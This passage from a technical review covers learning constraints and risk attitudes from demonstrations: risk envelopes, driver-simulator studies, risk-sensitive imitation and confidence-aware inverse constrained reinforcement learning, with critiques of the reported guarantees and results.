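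The algorithm is easy to combine with existing software because it only changes the reward at each step and passes the result to an ordinary solver such as PPO. It reduced the cost to zero on four navigation tasks, where an unconstrained agent's cost ranged from 38 to 207. The constrained agent received less reward on some tasks, including one that involved pressing buttons, where reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6, but it received more on a pushing task.

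Training took 5 to 10 million steps per task, because each adjustment of the penalty and the CVaR threshold requires a nearly optimal policy. ICRL would repeat this training for every update of the constraint.

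## Inferring the demonstrator's attitude to risk

The methods described so far assume the demonstrator keeps within a limit and try to infer it. Another line of research assumes she weighs bad outcomes against good ones in every decision, with no limit on the resulting rate of accidents. For example, a cyclist who rides close to parked cars may just give a collision less weight, compared with the minutes she saves, than other cyclists do, without having a tolerated rate of collisions in mind. The learner then has to estimate that weight, and the violation rate in the recordings is only a by-product of it.

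Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people are neutral about risk and minimise their average cost. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, extend a method that Majumdar, Singh and others introduced in 2017 to replace this assumption. They motivate it with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people draw from the first urn when a red ball pays 10 dollars, and they still do when a black ball pays instead. No single guess about the second urn explains both choices, because a person who thinks it contains few red balls should want to draw from it when black pays.

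### A set of pessimistic probabilities

A set of guesses does explain both choices. Suppose a decision has $L$ possible outcomes, and let $Z(j)$ be the cost of outcome $j$. The demonstrator judges the decision by

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \; \sum_{j=1}^{L} q(j)\, Z(j),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of probability distributions called the risk envelope. She takes the highest average cost that any distribution in the set produces, and then picks the action for which this figure is lowest. If the envelope for the second urn contains every possible mixture, the worst case is always that no ball of the paying colour is there, so the first urn looks better whichever colour pays.

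The size of the envelope determines how cautious she is. If it contains only the true distribution, she is risk-neutral. If it contains every distribution, she plans for the worst outcome, however unlikely. CVaR lies in between. With a tail fraction of 25%, its envelope contains the distributions that make no outcome more than four times as likely as it really is.

Any rule of this form is a coherent risk measure, meaning it has four properties. A decision that never costs more than another is never riskier, adding a fixed cost adds the same amount to the risk, doubling every cost doubles the risk, and the risk of two costs together is never more than the sum of their separate risks. Conversely, every measure with these properties has an envelope, so estimating the envelope doesn't require assuming CVaR or any other particular formula.

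### One choice, one cut

Singh and colleagues first treat a single decision whose cost function the learner knows. They use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are equations that a locally optimal solution of a constrained problem must satisfy. Let $u^*$ be the action that the demonstrator chose and $g(u^*)$ the list of its costs under each outcome. If no small change of action would have helped her, some distribution $v$ must balance the gains and losses of such a change. The learner finds the highest average cost that a distribution of this kind allows:

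$$\tau' = \max_{v}\; g(u^*)^{\top} v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla_u\, g(u^*)^{\top} v = 0 .$$

If the action is at the edge of its range, such as a pedal pressed to the floor, the condition fixes only the sign of the gradient. Some mixture of the worst distributions in the demonstrator's true envelope meets the condition, so $\tau'$ is at least as high as the risk she assigned to her action. No distribution in her envelope can therefore give the action an average cost above $\tau'$, so the learner discards every distribution that does.

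Suppose a driver follows a car that may brake. The best gap is 60 metres if it brakes and 20 metres if it doesn't. The cost of any other gap is the square of its distance from the best one, measured in tens of metres. The driver keeps 36 metres, so her cost is $2.4^2 = 5.76$ if the car brakes and $1.6^2 = 2.56$ if it doesn't. With $v$ as the probability of braking, the KKT condition is

$$-2v(2.4) + 2(1-v)(1.6) = 0 ,$$

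which gives $v = 0.4$. The average cost at that probability is $0.4 \times 5.76 + 0.6 \times 2.56 = 3.84$. Every probability of braking $q$ in her envelope must therefore satisfy $5.76q + 2.56(1-q) \le 3.84$, or $q \le 0.4$. One observed gap has removed everything above 40%.

If the car really brakes 10% of the time, a risk-neutral driver would keep 24 metres, so the extra 12 metres measure this driver's caution. A CVaR with a tail fraction of 25% would produce exactly her choice, because it counts a 10% risk as 40%. But a risk-neutral driver who wrongly believes that the car brakes 40% of the time would make the same choice, so the cut can't distinguish risk aversion from a mistaken belief.

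The cut also doesn't determine the lower end of the envelope. To find it, the learner needs a situation where the outcome is worse if the car ahead doesn't brake. Suppose the driver is following a friend to an unfamiliar address, and the cost rises by 20 whenever the friend doesn't brake and might get away. A driver whose envelope runs from 10% to 40% then stays 24 metres behind, and the same calculation removes everything below 10%.

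Some choices don't rule out any distributions. At 40 metres the cost is 4 whether or not the car brakes, so every distribution gives the same average cost. In the original situation, any driver whose envelope includes 50% keeps this gap, however narrow or wide the envelope is. The learner starts with all distributions and discards only those that the choices rule out, so its estimate always contains the true envelope. An agent that acts on the estimate therefore never rates a decision as less risky than the demonstrator would.

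Researchers in distributionally robust optimisation use the same worst-case formula to protect decisions against errors in the assumed probabilities. They usually define the set by a reference distribution and a radius, so inferring how conservative someone is means estimating the radius. The driver's gap implies a radius of 30 percentage points if the reference probability is 10%, but only 15 if it is 25%. The estimate of her conservatism therefore depends on which reference probability the learner assumes she used.

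Singh and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations from a range of states, the estimated envelope predicts the demonstrator's choices exactly. The proof requires costs that are strictly convex in the action, and it does not show that the estimated envelope matches the true one. In a simulation with ten state variables, five controls and three possible disturbances, the estimate came close to the true envelope after about 20 demonstrations.

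The method can also handle an unknown cost function if the cost is a weighted sum of known features. The KKT conditions then contain products of probabilities and weights, and the learner treats each product as one unknown. Adding up the products gives separate but approximate estimates of the probabilities and the weights, because the method doesn't force the products to be consistent with each other. With 200 demonstrations in the simulated system, the estimated weights clustered near the true ones.

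### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Driving involves a sequence of decisions, which makes the cuts impractical. A driver prepares for several things that the car ahead might do, but the recording contains only her reaction to what it did. The learner would have to reconstruct all the other reactions, and the resulting equations are too hard to solve. Singh and colleagues therefore replace the cuts with a statistical fit. They fix the directions of the envelope's sides, then search for the side positions and cost weights that make the observed driving most probable. They assume the driver usually, but not always, picks the manoeuvre with the lowest assessed risk. The fitted envelope is no longer guaranteed to contain the true one.

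Ten people drove in a simulator behind a car whose manoeuvre was chosen at random every 1.5 seconds. The car accelerated, braked or carried on with 30% probability each, and changed lanes with 10% probability. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities. They had to follow as closely as possible without colliding. After a minute of practice, each drove for one minute to provide training data and another to provide test data.

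The researchers compared their model with a risk-neutral one that used the true probabilities. The table gives the reduction in prediction error over 51 segments of test driving. A negative number means the risk-neutral model did better.

| Participant | Distance to the car ahead | Forward speed | Sideways position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 12.7% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 22.0% | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 5.0% | −2.7% |
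| 4 | 2.6% | −0.3% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 14.3% | 4.8% |
| 6 | 14.9% | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| 7 | 3.9% | 8.1% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 9.7% | 10.5% | 7.3% |
| 9 | 18.6% | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| 10 | 10.1% | 10.4% | 21.4% |

The differences between people look plausible. Participant 2 stayed about six car lengths behind on average, and the risk-sensitive model inferred an envelope that put the chance of braking between 50% and 85%. Participant 4 stayed about three car lengths behind, and the inferred envelope had little spread or bias, so the risk-sensitive and risk-neutral models predicted the distance about equally well. For participant 2, the risk-sensitive model did worse on a few segments where the cars were far apart. When the cars were close, it correctly predicted that the driver would brake, and the risk-neutral model did not.

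Whether the improvement comes from attitudes to risk is less clear. A model with eight extra adjustable parameters may simply fit a person's driving better. The average reduction was about 11% in both directions, although Singh and colleagues say that the sideways gains were less significant because the risk in this game lay mainly in the leader's acceleration and braking. Participant 4, whom they classify as risk-neutral, had a sideways reduction of 12%.

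Participant 2's envelope also leaves out the true 30%. If this driver had known the probabilities and only disliked risk, the envelope would contain the true probabilities. The driver may have believed that the car braked more often than it did, which is quite possible after a minute or two of experience. Fitting a risk-neutral model along with the driver's beliefs about the probabilities would have tested this, but the only risk-neutral model in the comparison used the true probabilities.

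Singh and colleagues also argue that changing the cost weights can't replace a risk measure, because both models learned very similar weights for participant 2. However, the weight on coming too close to the car ahead, which is the most relevant to a collision, was about twice as large in the risk-sensitive model (0.092 against 0.047).

### Choosing situations that reveal more

A learner that only watches may see the same kind of choice repeatedly. If the driver in the earlier example keeps 36 metres twenty times, the last nineteen observations add nothing. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lets the learner influence what happens next. This is realistic when the learner is a robot, since the human often has to respond to its actions.

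The direction of a cut depends on the pattern of costs across outcomes, which the learner can predict without knowing the envelope. Before each step, it simulates the patterns that could result from each of its possible manoeuvres and compares them with the patterns behind earlier cuts that removed something. It then favours manoeuvres likely to lead to cuts in new directions. With the driver, the learner would follow a braking scenario with one in which she might lose her friend.

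Chen and colleagues tested this in 30 runs on each of six randomly generated systems with simulated demonstrators. The active learner's predictions improved faster and varied less between runs than the passive learner's. The passive learner also converged, but some runs were slow because the demonstrations repeated one another.

Chen and colleagues could not repeat the comparison with people, because participants changed their driving style between sessions. They instead examined one continuous session of car-following and asked whether their scheme would have favoured the manoeuvres that turned out to be informative. In the most informative case, it would have chosen acceleration with a probability of 42%, hardly more than the 40% the paper gives for ordinary sampling. (The paper's three probabilities for ordinary sampling add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong.) The benefit for human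 demonstrators remains untested. Chen and colleagues also point out that the method assumes a fixed envelope, whereas people revise their judgement of risk as they gain experience.

### Gains and losses

A coherent risk measure whose envelope contains the true probabilities never rates a gamble as better than its average, but people sometimes do, particularly when they face losses. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) models this with value functions from behavioural economics, which measure each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. In the version from prospect theory, a person can avoid risk when facing gains and seek it when facing losses, and a loss can count for more than a gain of the same size.

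A simple value function multiplies gains by $1-\kappa$ and losses by $1+\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is between −1 and 1. The value $Q$ of a gamble is the reference point at which the weighted gains and losses average to zero. For an even chance of winning 10 or nothing, this means $(1-\kappa)(10 - Q) = (1+\kappa)Q$, so $Q = 5(1-\kappa)$. A risk-neutral person has $\kappa = 0$ and values the gamble at its average, 5. Someone with $\kappa = 0.5$ values it at 2.5, and someone with $\kappa = -0.5$ values it at 7.5. In a sequence of decisions, the same rule applies at every step to the difference between what the person got and what she expected.

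The inverse method adjusts the parameters of the value function by gradient descent until the model's behaviour fits the recordings. The values depend on the parameters only through an equation that must hold at every state, so it isn't obvious that a gradient exists. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that it does and that the learner can compute it. They demonstrate the method on a gridworld and on a model of ride-sharing passengers who respond to price changes, using travel times and prices from a real company. Singh and colleagues object that the designer must choose the form of the value function in advance, and that the learner must solve the forward problem again at every gradient step. The second objection also applies to nearly all ICRL methods.

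### Matching the demonstrator's worst episodes

A learner can also respect the demonstrator's attitude to risk without working out what it is. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use her own record as the standard. If $\pi_E$ is her policy, the learner solves

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[C^{\pi}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(C^{\pi}\big) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(C^{\pi_E}\big) .$$

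The worst episodes in the recordings determine the budget, so nobody has to choose it. Because the cost is unknown, the learner trains a second network to find a cost that is higher for its own episodes than for the demonstrator's, both on average and in the tail. It then changes its policy to close the gap.

Ordinary imitation learning matches only how often the learner and the demonstrator visit each state and action. Lacotte and colleagues prove that two policies whose visits differ by $\delta$ can differ in CVaR by $\delta/\alpha$ or more, where $\alpha$ is the tail fraction. At a tail fraction of 30%, the difference in CVaR can therefore be more than three times the difference in visits.

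They tested the method on four control tasks with added noise and a tail fraction of 30%. On the cart-and-pole task, where a lower score is better, the demonstrator's CVaR was −294. Ordinary imitation reached −109, an earlier method that compares the learner's tail with the demonstrator's *average* reached −163, and the new method reached −208. On two simulated robots, the new method's lead over the earlier one was smaller than the uncertainty in the results. On the pendulum, every learner did far worse than the demonstrator.

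The robot demonstrators learned on versions of the tasks without noise, so they had no reason to develop an attitude to risk. The method also needs plenty of data, since only 30 of the researchers' 100 recordings per task belong to the worst 30%. The designer still picks the tail fraction, so the learner matches one summary of the demonstrator's tail without finding out which part of it she cared about.

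### A spread of rewards instead of a single value

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) keeps the attitude to risk fixed and infers how variable the rewards are. The learner represents the reward for each action as a probability distribution. It adjusts these distributions so that the demonstrator's total reward is at least as good as the learner's at every level, from the worst episodes to the best, not only on average. The policy then maximises a risk measure, by default the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

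In a small gridworld, a risk-averse agent could go to a goal with a reliable reward or to one whose reward had a standard deviation of 1. It went to the reliable goal in nine of ten episodes. From recordings of these episodes, the learner inferred that both goals were valuable and that one was uncertain. A Bayesian method that matches only averages missed the uncertainty. On three simulated robots with rare random penalties, the learner earned between 98% and 103% of the demonstrator's reward using ten recordings, while directly copying the demonstrator's actions earned between 39% and 89%.

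These results depend on the assumed attitude to risk. For a normal distribution, the average of the worst 5% is about 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, and the average of the worst 50% is about 0.80 below. If the demonstrator goes by the worst 5% but the learner assumes the worst 50%, the learner needs a standard deviation about 2.6 times as large to explain the same avoidance. Wu and colleagues report that the choice of risk measure matters little if it is fairly close to the demonstrator's, and they leave learning it from demonstrations to future work. They also tested the method on recordings of mice, where the inferred rewards correlated with measured dopamine levels at about 0.3.

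### A preference or a limit

A risk-averse objective and a chance constraint can explain the same recordings, but they describe different attitudes to risk. A demonstrator with a risk-averse objective weighs risk against reward at every level, so she refuses even a tiny risk if the reward is small enough and accepts a large one if the reward is big enough. A demonstrator with a chance constraint ignores risk below her limit and refuses any risk above it, whatever the reward.

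Suppose a driver can take a safe road or a faster mountain road with some chance of a crash. One driver refuses any trip with a crash risk above 5% and otherwise takes the mountain road. Another minimises the CVaR of her total cost at a tail fraction of 25%, counting time saved as a negative cost. She treats a crash as four times as likely as it is, and takes the mountain road if the time saved is worth more than the expected cost of a crash at that higher probability.

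| Chance of a crash | Cost of a crash | Value of the time saved | Driver with a 5% limit | Driver with a risk-averse objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10 | mountain road | mountain road |
| 6% | 100 | 10 | safe road | safe road |
| 1% | 100 | 2 | mountain road | safe road |
| 6% | 100 | 50 | safe road | mountain road |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | mountain road | safe road |

Both drivers make the same choices when the time saved is worth 10 and a crash costs 100. Their choices differ when the reward changes while the risk stays the same, or when crashes become more severe but no more frequent.

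A learner that assumed CVaR could also detect that the driver with the limit doesn't fit. She accepts a 1% risk to save 2, which under CVaR means she overweights crashes by a factor of at most 2. She refuses a 6% risk to save 50, which means the factor is at least 8.3. No tail fraction satisfies both conditions.

No coherent risk measure can reproduce a chance constraint in general. Consider two independent jobs, each with a 4% chance of an accident that costs 100. A 5% limit permits each job alone but forbids the pair, which has a 7.8% chance of at least one accident. If risk is the smallest cost that is exceeded at most 5% of the time, each job has a risk of 0 and the pair has a risk of 100. This breaks the rule that a coherent measure never gives two costs together a higher risk than the sum of their separate risks. A learner that looks for a risk envelope therefore excludes this kind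 of limit before seeing any data.

The mixture of roads a driver takes over many trips is also evidence of her attitude to risk. A driver who caps her overall crash rate at 5%, rather than the risk of each trip, can take a road with a 6% risk on five trips out of six. A driver who minimises CVaR gains nothing by mixing, because a mixture of two roads never has a lower CVaR than the better road alone. If she does mix, she is careless or nearly indifferent between the roads, and the proportions should shift with the reward, as the courier's would under a penalty but not under a budget.

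None of the driving experiments above ran these tests. Singh and colleagues gave every participant the same instructions and the same set of manoeuvres with fixed probabilities, and Chen and colleagues varied the manoeuvres but not the rewards or the severity of a crash. The ride-sharing model includes changing prices, but its passengers weigh fares against travel time, not against a violation they might limit. Most studies of limits use simulated demonstrators that the researchers built to obey a limit.

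The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could tell participants in a driving simulator the crash rate on each road, then vary the bonus for arriving early and the penalty for crashing. Telling them the rates would keep researchers from confusing a dislike of risk with a mistaken belief about how likely a crash is. Some people would probably fit neither model exactly, because a driver can respect a firm limit and still prefer less risk below it.

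## Letting the user set a confidence level

A learner with too few recordings can infer the wrong limit even when the demonstrator has a firm limit and a settled attitude to risk. In an example from *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), two demonstrators cross a grid of grass, rock, water and ordinary tiles. One prefers grass, the other prefers rock, and neither steps on water. The algorithm correctly infers a ban on the water tiles, but because it has too little data, it also bans several ordinary tiles that neither demonstrator happened to visit.

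Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues introduced confidence-aware ICRL in 2024 to control the uncertainty that comes from this ignorance. The user chooses the confidence level, which is the probability that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one. With few demonstrations, the inferred constraint should be strict. As more arrive, the learner should be able to loosen it at the same confidence level.

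### A distribution over constraints

To attach a confidence level to a constraint, a learner needs a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single best guess. Bayesian ICRL, an early method of this kind, draws many candidate sets of forbidden states and gives more weight to those that make the demonstrations probable. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that drawing whole sets is impractical when states vary continuously.

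Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a neural network to output a distribution for each state-action pair. Their method, variational ICRL, describes the feasibility $\phi$ of a pair by a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to $\phi^{\alpha_1-1}(1-\phi)^{\alpha_2-1}$ and its mean is $\alpha_1/(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$. Raising $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ in proportion makes it narrower. Training maximises

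$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(D \mid \phi)\big] \;-\; \sum_{(s,a)} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\phi \mid s,a)\,\|\,p(\phi)\big),$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $q$ is the learned distribution, and $p$ is the prior, a distribution that the designer chooses in advance. The first term is the maximum-entropy likelihood. The second measures how far the learned distribution has moved from the prior. It discourages the network from forbidding too much, and also regulates how widely its distributions spread.

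The benchmark compares this method with the hard-constraint method of Anwar and colleagues, which uses the same likelihood to learn a single feasibility function. The table gives averages over 100 test runs. The reward includes only what the agent earned before breaking the constraint.

| Task | Violations, variational | Violations, single constraint | Reward, variational | Reward, single constraint |
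|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0% | 40% | 3,810 | 3,020 |
| Ant | 2% | 0% | 13,700 | 8,550 |
| Biased Pendulum | 39% | 73% | 6.64 | 1.02 |
| Walker | 7% | 19% | 93 | 127 |
| Swimmer | 59% | 88% | 191 | 64 |
| Highway, speed limit | 24% | 31% | −0.90 | 0.97 |
| Highway, distance | 31% | 41% | 4.60 | 2.15 |

The variational method violated the constraint less often on six of the seven tasks and earned more reward on five. Modelling a distribution therefore seems to help, but violation rates of 39% and 59% are far too high for a safety rule.

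Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues object that such methods end up using the mean of the distribution, which corresponds to no particular confidence level. In the benchmark paper, however, Liu and colleagues say that they draw constraints from the distribution and that the agent is cautious because it must satisfy all of them. But if the agent limits its average cost and sees a new draw at each update, the draws average out to the mean, so the objection probably holds in practice.

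The training objective also does little to narrow the distribution as demonstrations accumulate. Both terms are sums over the data, so recording every demonstration twice would double both and leave the best distribution unchanged. Exact Bayesian inference would count the second copies as new evidence and produce a narrower distribution.

### The cautious end of the distribution

Confidence-aware ICRL (Ganapathi Subramanian et al.) scores each whole trajectory $\tau$ by $\phi(\tau)$, the fraction of people who would judge it safe. For a tight lane change on a busy road, this might be 80%. Because the fraction is unknown, the method represents uncertainty about it with a Beta distribution.

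Let $\lambda$ now be the confidence level, not the penalty weight of earlier sections. The score of a trajectory is the highest value that the true fraction reaches or exceeds with probability $\lambda$:

$$P\big(\phi(\tau) \ge \phi^*(\tau)\big) = \lambda .$$

The score $\phi^*$ takes the place of the feasibility function. It is the $1-\lambda$ quantile of the distribution, so at 90% confidence only a tenth of the probability lies below it. A lower score means a stricter constraint.

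The two parameters of a Beta distribution act like counts of evidence. If nine out of ten people who watched the lane change had called it safe, a learner that started with a uniform prior would have $\alpha_1 = 10$ and $\alpha_2 = 2$, one more than each count. The table shows the resulting scores and the scores for ten times as much evidence in the same proportions.

| Evidence | Mean | 30% confidence | 50% | 70% | 90% |
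|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 safe, 1 unsafe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 90 safe, 10 unsafe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

With ten times the evidence, the score at 90% confidence rises from 0.69 to 0.85, while the mean rises only from 0.83 to 0.89. Collecting more data therefore gives a user who requires 90% confidence a noticeably looser constraint. With no evidence, the score is 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.3 at 70%, so unfamiliar behaviour looks forbidden until there is evidence that it is allowed.

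The table also shows that the mean is not especially cautious. With ten counts it corresponds to a confidence level of about 57%, and with a hundred to about 53%. A user who asks for 30% gets a looser constraint than the mean gives.

### Counts that come from a network

Nobody actually polls ten people about each trajectory, so the learner needs another source of counts. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues use a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, to compare the trajectory $\tau$ with each demonstration in turn. Comparison $i$ produces two numbers between 0 and 1, $\sigma^1_i$ for evidence that $\tau$ is feasible and $\sigma^2_i$ for evidence that it isn't. Adding them up over $N$ demonstrations gives

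$$\alpha_1 = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma^1_i, \qquad \alpha_2 = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma^2_i .$$

These sums are pseudo-counts. For example, a trajectory that closely resembles 80 of 100 demonstrations might receive about 80 feasible counts. More demonstrations allow larger sums and a narrower distribution, so the amount of data affects how conservative the constraint is.

The network's weights $w$ maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations, with $\phi^*_w$ in place of the usual feasibility function:

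$$\max_w \; \sum_{\tau \in D} \Big[\beta R(\tau) + \log \phi^*_w(\tau)\Big] - N \log Z(w), \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau} e^{\beta R(\tau)}\, \phi^*_w(\tau).$$

The algorithm follows the usual ICRL loop and recomputes $\phi^*_w$ at the chosen confidence level in every round. (In the printed algorithm, the policy step puts an upper limit on $\phi^*$ itself, which would steer the agent towards forbidden behaviour. The limit should apply to the cost, $1-\phi^*$.)

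The quantile of a Beta distribution has no simple formula, so the researchers look it up in a table with steps of 0.001 and estimate its gradient from how much it changes over a small step. They also reuse older trajectories, as Anwar and colleagues do.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* describes a drawback of the usual way to score a whole trajectory, which is to multiply the feasibility of every step. One unfamiliar step can bring the product close to zero, so the agent is penalised for the entire episode and gets no credit for returning to safety. Trajectories with uncertain steps, where the feasibility is near 0.5, can also look attractive if their reward is high enough. Comparing trajectories directly with demonstrations avoids the multiplication, but a single score for an episode still doesn't show the agent which step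 was at fault.

### Five robots and a highway

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on the benchmark's seven tasks. Five use the simulated robots from Xu and Liu's tests, with twice as much noise in their movements (a standard deviation of 0.2). In the other two, an agent drives in recorded highway traffic and must stay at least 20 metres from other cars in one task and below 40 metres per second in the other. The robot demonstrations come from an agent trained with the true constraint, excluding any episodes that violated it. Each experiment ran 50 times. The baselines were variational ICRL, the hard-constraint method, an adapted imitation method and a binary classifier.

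At a confidence level of 70%, the violation rate fell below 30% during training on every robot except the Biased Pendulum, and the method earned more reward than the baselines. It also did better on the two highway tasks. In the final tests, 50 of the 56 comparisons with the baselines were statistically significant at the 5% level, and five of the six exceptions involved the Biased Pendulum. (The sixth was the difference in reward between the new method and the binary classifier on HalfCheetah.)

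The two measures are related because the reward includes only trajectories without a violation. An agent that violates the constraint less often will usually score higher on both. The researchers attribute the advantage to how training begins. Other methods start with a poor constraint and an agent that pursues reward aggressively, and the agent then has to unlearn that behaviour. A high confidence level makes the agent cautious from the first round.

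They also ran a smaller comparison with the average-cost method of Gaurav and colleagues on the ant and HalfCheetah. Confidence-aware ICRL had fewer violations and higher reward on both.

In the Biased Pendulum task, a pole on a cart earns up to ten times as much reward per step on the forbidden side as on the permitted side. Confidence-aware ICRL had a lower violation rate there than the baselines, but its rate stayed high even with 300 demonstrations.

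To test the confidence setting, the researchers trained the walker on 150 demonstrations at levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Both the violation rate and the reward fell as the level rose. They found that 70% to 80% gave the best balance across the robots. This is good evidence, at least on one robot, that a user can raise the level to make the agent more cautious or lower it to make the agent less so. But any setting that scales a penalty would have this effect, so the experiment doesn't show that a setting of 90% provides 90% confidence.

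Training is slow because at every update the network compares every trajectory from the policy with every demonstration. The robot experiments took 80 hours on average on a machine with two Nvidia A100 graphics processors, and the highway experiments took 95. The researchers acknowledge that the method is slower than its predecessors and doesn't scale well to very large sets of demonstrations.

### Deciding whether to collect more demonstrations

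If more data loosens the constraint at a fixed confidence level, the user can use the agent's reward to judge whether there is enough data. The user chooses a confidence level and a target reward. The learner infers a constraint, trains a policy within it and measures the reward. If the reward falls short of the target, the user collects more demonstrations and tries again.

The researchers ran this test at a confidence level of 80%. The walker earned more reward as the number of demonstrations rose from 100 to 200 to 300, and its violation rate eventually fell below 20% in all three cases. The other robots showed much the same pattern, again except for the Biased Pendulum. In another experiment on the walker, the researchers raised the target reward from 1,000 to 2,000 in steps of 200, and the minimum number of demonstrations needed rose with it. Using 20,000 demonstrations gave only slightly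 better results than using 300.

In practice, the test can fail in several ways. If the true constraint makes the target unattainable, more data will not help, and the user can only guess that this has happened when the reward stops rising. A poorly trained policy would also look like a shortage of data.

A more serious problem is that an overly loose constraint passes easily. An agent that ignores the true constraint usually earns the most reward, because otherwise the constraint wouldn't be binding. The experiments avoid this by leaving out the reward from trajectories that violate the true constraint, but a practitioner doesn't know the true constraint and can measure only the total reward. The test therefore depends entirely on the confidence level being right.

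Repeating the test also weakens the guarantee. Suppose each round has a 10% chance of producing a constraint that is too loose. Five independent rounds would have a 41% chance of producing at least one such constraint, and the procedure tends to stop at a loose constraint because it allows more reward. Successive rounds share most of their demonstrations, so the actual chance would be lower than 41%, but it could still be higher than 10%.

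The test shows how much data is missing but doesn't identify which demonstrations to collect. If the first 100 recordings all follow the same road, another 100 on that road add little information about the surrounding streets. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), the learner chooses start and goal states for the next demonstrations to reduce its uncertainty about the constraint.

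### Confidence in a constraint and the rate of violations

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues take a violation rate below 30% as a sign that the 70% confidence level holds. They interpret the results at 80% and at the four levels on the walker the same way. But the violation rate describes the agent's episodes, not the inferred constraint that the confidence level refers to.

Suppose a robot earns reward by moving backwards but must not go past −3 metres. In each of 50 separate runs, a learner infers this limit from demonstrations, and an agent then trains within the inferred limit. The relationship between the violation rate and the share of runs with a strict enough limit can vary widely.

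| Inferred line in the 50 runs | Behaviour of the agents | Runs with a strict enough line | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.9 in 35 runs, −3.1 in 15 | always go up to the inferred line | 70% | 30% |
| −3.1 in every run | go past −3 in a fifth of episodes | 0% | 20% |
| −3 in every run | noise pushes them past −3 in 40% of episodes | 100% | 40% |

The researchers' reading works for the first row. However, it wrongly accepts the runs in the second row, where the learner never found a strict enough line, and wrongly rejects those in the third, where it always did. The high violation rate on the Biased Pendulum could therefore mean that the constraint was wrong or that the agent was poor at staying within it. At a confidence level of 30%, the check is very weak, because it accepts any violation rate below 70%.

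Even when the two figures agree, they mean different things to a user. In the first row, 35 of the 50 agents never break the rule and 15 break it in every episode. Someone who deploys one of them gets an agent that either never breaks the rule or always does, not one that breaks it 30% of the time.

A direct test would be easy in these simulators because the researchers know the true line. They could count how many of the 50 runs produce an inferred constraint at least as strict as that line. The paper does not report this count.

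The paper does include a calibration test on 500 scored trajectories, half of them allowed and half forbidden. Expected calibration error groups trajectories by score and averages the gap between each group's score and the accuracy of the labels based on that score. At a confidence level of 70%, the error was lower than for variational ICRL on four robots and about the same on the Biased Pendulum. This suggests the scores are informative, but it doesn't test the confidence level. If a group of trajectories has a score of 0.7 and 90% of them are allowed, the gap of 0.2 counts as an error, even though a cautious lower bound should be below the true share.

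The paper's closing remarks also reverse the condition on the driving gap. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues write that, at 90% confidence, the method can find a gap $d$ such that the true minimum safe gap is at least $d$ 90% of the time. A driver who kept that gap would be too close, or only just far enough away, 90% of the time. The constraint is at least as strict as the true one only if $d$ is at least as large as the true minimum gap.

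### What the 90% refers to

In confidence-aware ICRL, the statement $P(\phi(\tau) \ge \phi^*(\tau)) = \lambda$ is not a real guarantee, because the Beta distribution comes from a network trained for a different purpose rather than from counts of cases judged safe or unsafe. No demonstration shows an unsafe case, and no one labels the trajectories that the policy produces. The network learns to assign infeasible counts to a trajectory because the agent favoured it and the demonstrator did not.

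The training objective depends on the Beta distribution only through $\phi^*_w$. Suppose the likelihood is highest when some trajectory has a score of 0.69. The network can produce that score with 9 feasible counts and 1 infeasible count at 90% confidence, or with about 7.2 and 2.8 at 50% confidence. The counts change with the confidence level, when they ought to depend only on the evidence. A sufficiently flexible network trained to the optimum would therefore learn almost the same constraint at every level.

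The number of demonstrations limits the counts, but not by much. With 150 demonstrations, a trajectory can receive up to 150 feasible or 150 infeasible counts, and at either extreme the confidence level hardly changes its score. With 150 feasible counts, the score is 0.985 at 90% confidence and 0.998 at 30%. With 150 infeasible counts, it is 0.0007 at 90% and 0.008 at 30%.

The walker's behaviour did change with the level, so training evidently doesn't reach this optimum. The effect probably comes from the early rounds, when the network's counts are still moderate and a higher level lowers most scores, and from the limits of what the network can represent. The level therefore adjusts caution, but how strongly depends on the network, the length of training and the task. A user could tune it by trial, but couldn't know what 90% means on a new task without testing it there.

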